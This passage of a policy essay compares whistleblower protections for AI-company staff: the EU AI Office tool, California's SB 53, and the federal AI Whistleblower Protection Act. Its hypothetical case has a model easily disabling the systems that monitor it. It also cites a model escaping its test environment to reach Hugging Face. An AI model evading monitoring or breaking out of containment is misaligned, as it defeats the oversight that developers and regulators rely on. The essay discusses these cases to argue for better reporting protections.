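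People can report within the company or to an authority. For the most capable models, that authority is the European Commission's AI Office, which runs an encrypted reporting tool. The tool is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It lets the Office ask anonymous whistleblowers questions. The Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days, say within fourteen whether it has the power to act, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

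The tool accepts some reports for which the directive offers no protection. According to AIWI, it takes information about activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, whether or not they break the AI Act, but only people whose contracts come under EU law are protected from retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report but would have to rely on confidentiality for protection, and a company can sometimes work out who wrote a report from its contents.

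On the day the protection began, the AI Office also gained formal powers to investigate and enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It still prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An insider's report could make these dialogues much more productive because officials would know what to ask. But a very precise question might reveal to the company that an insider had talked. The AI Office does not appear to have published figures on how often people use the tool.

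### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, regardless of their job or the employer's size. It would protect them when they report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, or a security gap that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. William Saunders's testimony that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4 is an example of a report about such a gap.

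| | SB 53 | California's general law | EU directive, for AI Act reports | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Which claims count | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53's transparency rules | Breaches of federal, state or local rules | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law; poor responses to serious danger; security gaps |
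| Who may receive them | State attorney general, federal authorities, some people in the company | Government agencies, some people in the company | The company, authorities, and the public in limited circumstances | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, some people in the company |
| Proof | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence | The same | Presumption against the employer | The same as SB 53 |
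| Remedy | Early court orders, legal fees, other state remedies | Civil penalty of up to $10,000, among others | Depends on national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the employee could seek a jury trial in federal court. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

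The bill's time limits for suing are confusing. It bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee learned the relevant facts, and adds an outer limit of ten years. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, take the deadline to be whichever of the first two limits comes later. That is probably right, since otherwise the ten-year limit would never matter, but Congress could easily clarify the wording.

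Double back pay may also be worth less than it sounds. Gitau and colleagues warn that the case law on unvested shares is unsettled. If back pay means only salary, a researcher who earns $300,000 plus $1 million a year in vesting shares would receive $300,000 for six months out of work, less than the $500,000 of shares that would have vested. If back pay includes shares, the researcher would receive $1.3 million. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly and to protect employees whose visas depend on their jobs.

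The bill had made little visible progress by December 2026. It went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, which Senator Chuck Grassley does not chair. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, describes a letter of support that 22 groups sent to the committee's chairman, but the bill was still in committee more than a year later. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

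By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate version had not gone beyond the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In early December, The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still considering chip controls for the bill. There is no public sign that Congress has enacted the whistleblower protections in any form.

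Congress could also weaken California's existing whistleblower protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Whether its whistleblower chapter would survive depends on the federal wording, because a court might treat the chapter as either an AI law or an employment law. California's general whistleblower statute would be much safer because it is not specific to AI. Employees would lose the most if Congress overrode SB 53 without enacting a federal replacement for its protections.

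### One researcher and three disclosures

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco tests whether new models can switch off the systems that monitor them. The researcher's employer, a large frontier developer, has promised in its published framework not to release a model that can do this until it has added new safeguards. In the researcher's test, the latest model switches off the monitoring easily. Managers decide to release it anyway.

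The researcher writes a summary of the results, removes the details of how the model did it, and sends the summary to California's attorney general. SB 53 very probably protects this, because the researcher's job is to assess the risk of critical safety incidents and the attorney general is on the list of recipients. Arguing that the model might escape the company's control and cause a catastrophe would require the researcher to defend a belief about 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It would be easier to argue that the company is breaking its own framework, which the researcher needs only reasonable cause to believe. The redactions are sensible but make no legal difference here, and the company cannot use a confidentiality agreement to forbid the report.

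Two days later the researcher sends the same summary to an outside evaluator, a nonprofit whose staff understand the test much better than the attorney general's lawyers. SB 53 does not protect this disclosure, because a private evaluator is neither a government authority nor someone in the company. The general statute does not protect it either. If the researcher's manager had approved the exchange, the company might have no breach to punish, but that defence would come from the manager's permission, not from whistleblower law.

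At the end of the week the researcher gives the summary to a reporter. California's whistleblower statutes do not protect this either, and they make no exception for an employee whose earlier reports got no response. The redactions may persuade readers, or a judge, that the disclosure did little harm, but a reporter is still not a permitted recipient under the statutes.

The company then dismisses the researcher, citing only the disclosures to the evaluator and the reporter. If the researcher can show that the report to the attorney general also contributed to the decision, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them for the other two disclosures alone. That might be easy if the company has always dismissed people who gave internal test results to reporters. It would be harder if the company had cited only the disclosure to the evaluator, and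 colleagues had sent the evaluator similar summaries without being punished.

If the researcher had gone only to the evaluator and the reporter, the researcher would have almost no claim to whistleblower protection. The researcher's best argument would be that the company suspected them of planning to report a violation to the government.

The federal bill would give much the same results, although Gitau and colleagues would like it to name state attorneys general as recipients. Under EU law the reporter might be a lawful recipient, for instance if the authorities had failed to act in time or the danger was imminent. This invented example cannot settle a real dispute such as the one over OpenAI's 2026 dismissals, whose outcome would depend on jobs, permissions and documents that are not public.

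### Dangers that break no law

Supporters of the federal bill care most that it covers dangerous but lawful conduct. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model could break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face, and who warned a government body. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected that employee. Sayidali and colleagues argue that an employee should not have to identify a law that has been broken before alerting the government to a grave risk.

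The law would only stop a company from punishing an employee for telling the government about a danger. It would not declare the employee right or make the company change its plans. This weakens the objection that "danger" is a matter of opinion, so any employee who lost an internal argument could take it to the authorities. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" also has a long history, because federal employees have had this protection for decades, and courts can draw on that history when interpreting it.

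Charlie Bullock, interviewed on Lawfare's podcast *A Right to Warn*, saw no real downside to the bill and thought the most that could be said against it was that it did not go far enough. Companies' views on this point are harder to find. A California Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among SB 53's supporters and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among its opponents, but their positions were on SB 53 as a whole.

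Gitau and colleagues object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that an employee would have to establish both a danger and a poor response, and that a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. This probably overstates the burden, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that the response was inadequate. But the wording could delay warnings. An employee who has just discovered a danger has not yet seen the company fail to respond to it, so to be sure of protection, they might have to tell a manager and wait for an answer before going to a regulator.

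Lawmakers could also shrink the gap by making more dangerous conduct illegal. In September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Senate negotiators were debating whether to require AI companies to demonstrate reasonable precautions. If that became law, an employee could report reckless conduct as a violation, and ordinary whistleblower protections would often be enough. The EU is already closer to this, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

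### Contractors, former staff and evaluators

The case for covering former staff is strong because companies can retaliate against people who have left, for example by withholding shares or blacklisting them. The federal bill explicitly covers former staff. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* favors the bill over SB 53, partly because the bill covers more people and a wider range of disclosures.

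Even the federal bill would not protect some of the people best placed to report problems, because it defines an employer as somebody who pays the person doing the work. Gitau and colleagues point out that evaluators often test a developer's models under an unpaid partnership while a nonprofit pays their salaries. Under that definition, the six METR employees working inside Anthropic would probably have no protection against retaliation by Anthropic. Evaluators in this position might see a company report its test results selectively, which a regulator would want to know.

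Congress has passed a whistleblower law with unclear coverage before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud on shareholders. According to two senators who wrote that protection, the Labor Department read it narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered employees of a public company's contractors.

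Gitau and colleagues would extend the federal bill to anyone who receives access to a non-public system under a written agreement with its developer. A developer might reply that it would then admit fewer evaluators, since embedded evaluation is still voluntary in the United States. This worry is fair while companies can choose whom to admit, but it would be a much weaker objection if the law required them to admit evaluators.

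### Secrets and bad-faith reports

A report about a dangerous model may contain valuable or hazardous information, and a detailed account of a security gap could help a thief. SB 53 and the federal bill both address these risks mainly by limiting who may receive a report. SB 53 also requires California officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before sharing a report with another part of government.

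The federal bill is looser in one respect, because it protects reports to any member of Congress. An employee could report to any of 535 offices, and some presumably protect secrets less well than others. Congress could reduce the risk of leaks by setting up a secure channel for technical material. An employee can also reduce it considerably by sending a summary first, as in the example above, and letting the authority ask for more.

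AIWI and its allies would go further than either text and protect public disclosure when reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. The argument for this exception is strong when the government is unwilling to act. But letting an employee judge whether reporting would be futile is risky, because someone who distrusts the current administration might honestly consider every federal report futile and go straight to the press.

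Some reports will be false. A law based on reasonable belief protects honest mistakes but not deliberate lies, which seems right. Strategic reports are harder to handle. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could find and report a genuine safety problem, hoping the company will then be afraid to dismiss them. The two-stage test already gives such an employee some leverage, because the company must meet the higher standard of proof.

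Gitau and colleagues propose stronger protection, under which the law would presume retaliation if a company acted against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company proved otherwise. This is reasonable for most workers, who report problems so rarely that a dismissal soon after a report is suspicious. But safety researchers report problems often. If a researcher raises concerns in four months out of five, the chance of having raised at least one in the three months before an unrelated dismissal is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. Many of those concerns would be too minor to qualify as protected reports, which would lower the figure, but the presumption could still cover a large share of dismissals from safety teams. The contributing-factor test seems better suited to safety researchers because it lets a court consider evidence other than timing.

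### A recipient who can judge the claim

Protecting whistleblowers does little good if nobody who receives their reports can understand them. A state attorney general employs lawyers, but specialists may need weeks to assess a claim that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of deception. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to best practice, includes requirements for the receiving agency as well as for the employer.

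The attorney general was the safest recipient for the hypothetical researcher's test results but could do the least with them. The evaluator could do the most, but the researcher had no protection for sharing the results there. SB 53 lets the attorney general pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but it does not mention private evaluators. One improvement would be to let the attorney general consult approved evaluators under a duty of secrecy, some of whom might come from California's new system of independent audits. Another would be to let employees report directly to a state-recognised auditor. The auditor would need to be independent of the company, which is difficult if the company pays for the audit.

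The EU's AI Office looks like the best-placed body so far to receive insiders' reports, because it supervises these models and already holds technical discussions with the companies that make them. It will be easier to judge how well the office handles a difficult report once it has publicly acted on one.

### Cash awards

Some American laws provide for paying whistleblowers as well as protecting them. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and usually receives between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. When a tip leads to more than $1 million in penalties, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects. SB 53 and the federal bill offer no award, but one proposal before the New York City Council would give whistleblowers a share of penalties.

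Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* calculates that whistleblowers' tips accounted for around 70% of the money the United States recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. The firm represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in award programmes, but its figure comes from Justice Department statistics. The figure does not measure how much of the money was recovered because of the awards, since some people would have come forward without an award and investigators would have found some of the frauds themselves.

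Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of 216 corporate frauds offers a better test. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Awards under the False Claims Act are common in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that money encourages employees to report fraud.

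It is less clear that the same design would work for AI. The awards are a share of the penalty, and SB 53 caps penalties for breaking its transparency rules at $1 million per violation. A 10% to 30% share of that maximum would be $100,000 to $300,000. The largest award for a single violation would replace only about 15% of the nearly $2 million that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

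A lawful danger produces no penalty, so an award paid as a share of penalties would be worth nothing. Such awards would encourage employees to report false statements and breaches of safety frameworks, the cases already easiest to prove, but would not reward someone who foresaw a catastrophe that no rule forbade. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for information that leads it to order a safety fix, whether or not anyone had broken the law. Officials would have to decide which warnings had been useful, and would need technical help to do so.

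Critics of awards also worry that employees will wait for a violation to grow before they report it. Delay in reporting a dangerous model could lead to deaths, not just the financial losses of a fraud case, so the timing of the report should affect the payment. The Securities and Exchange Commission reduces awards for people who delay unreasonably, and an AI programme could copy that rule.
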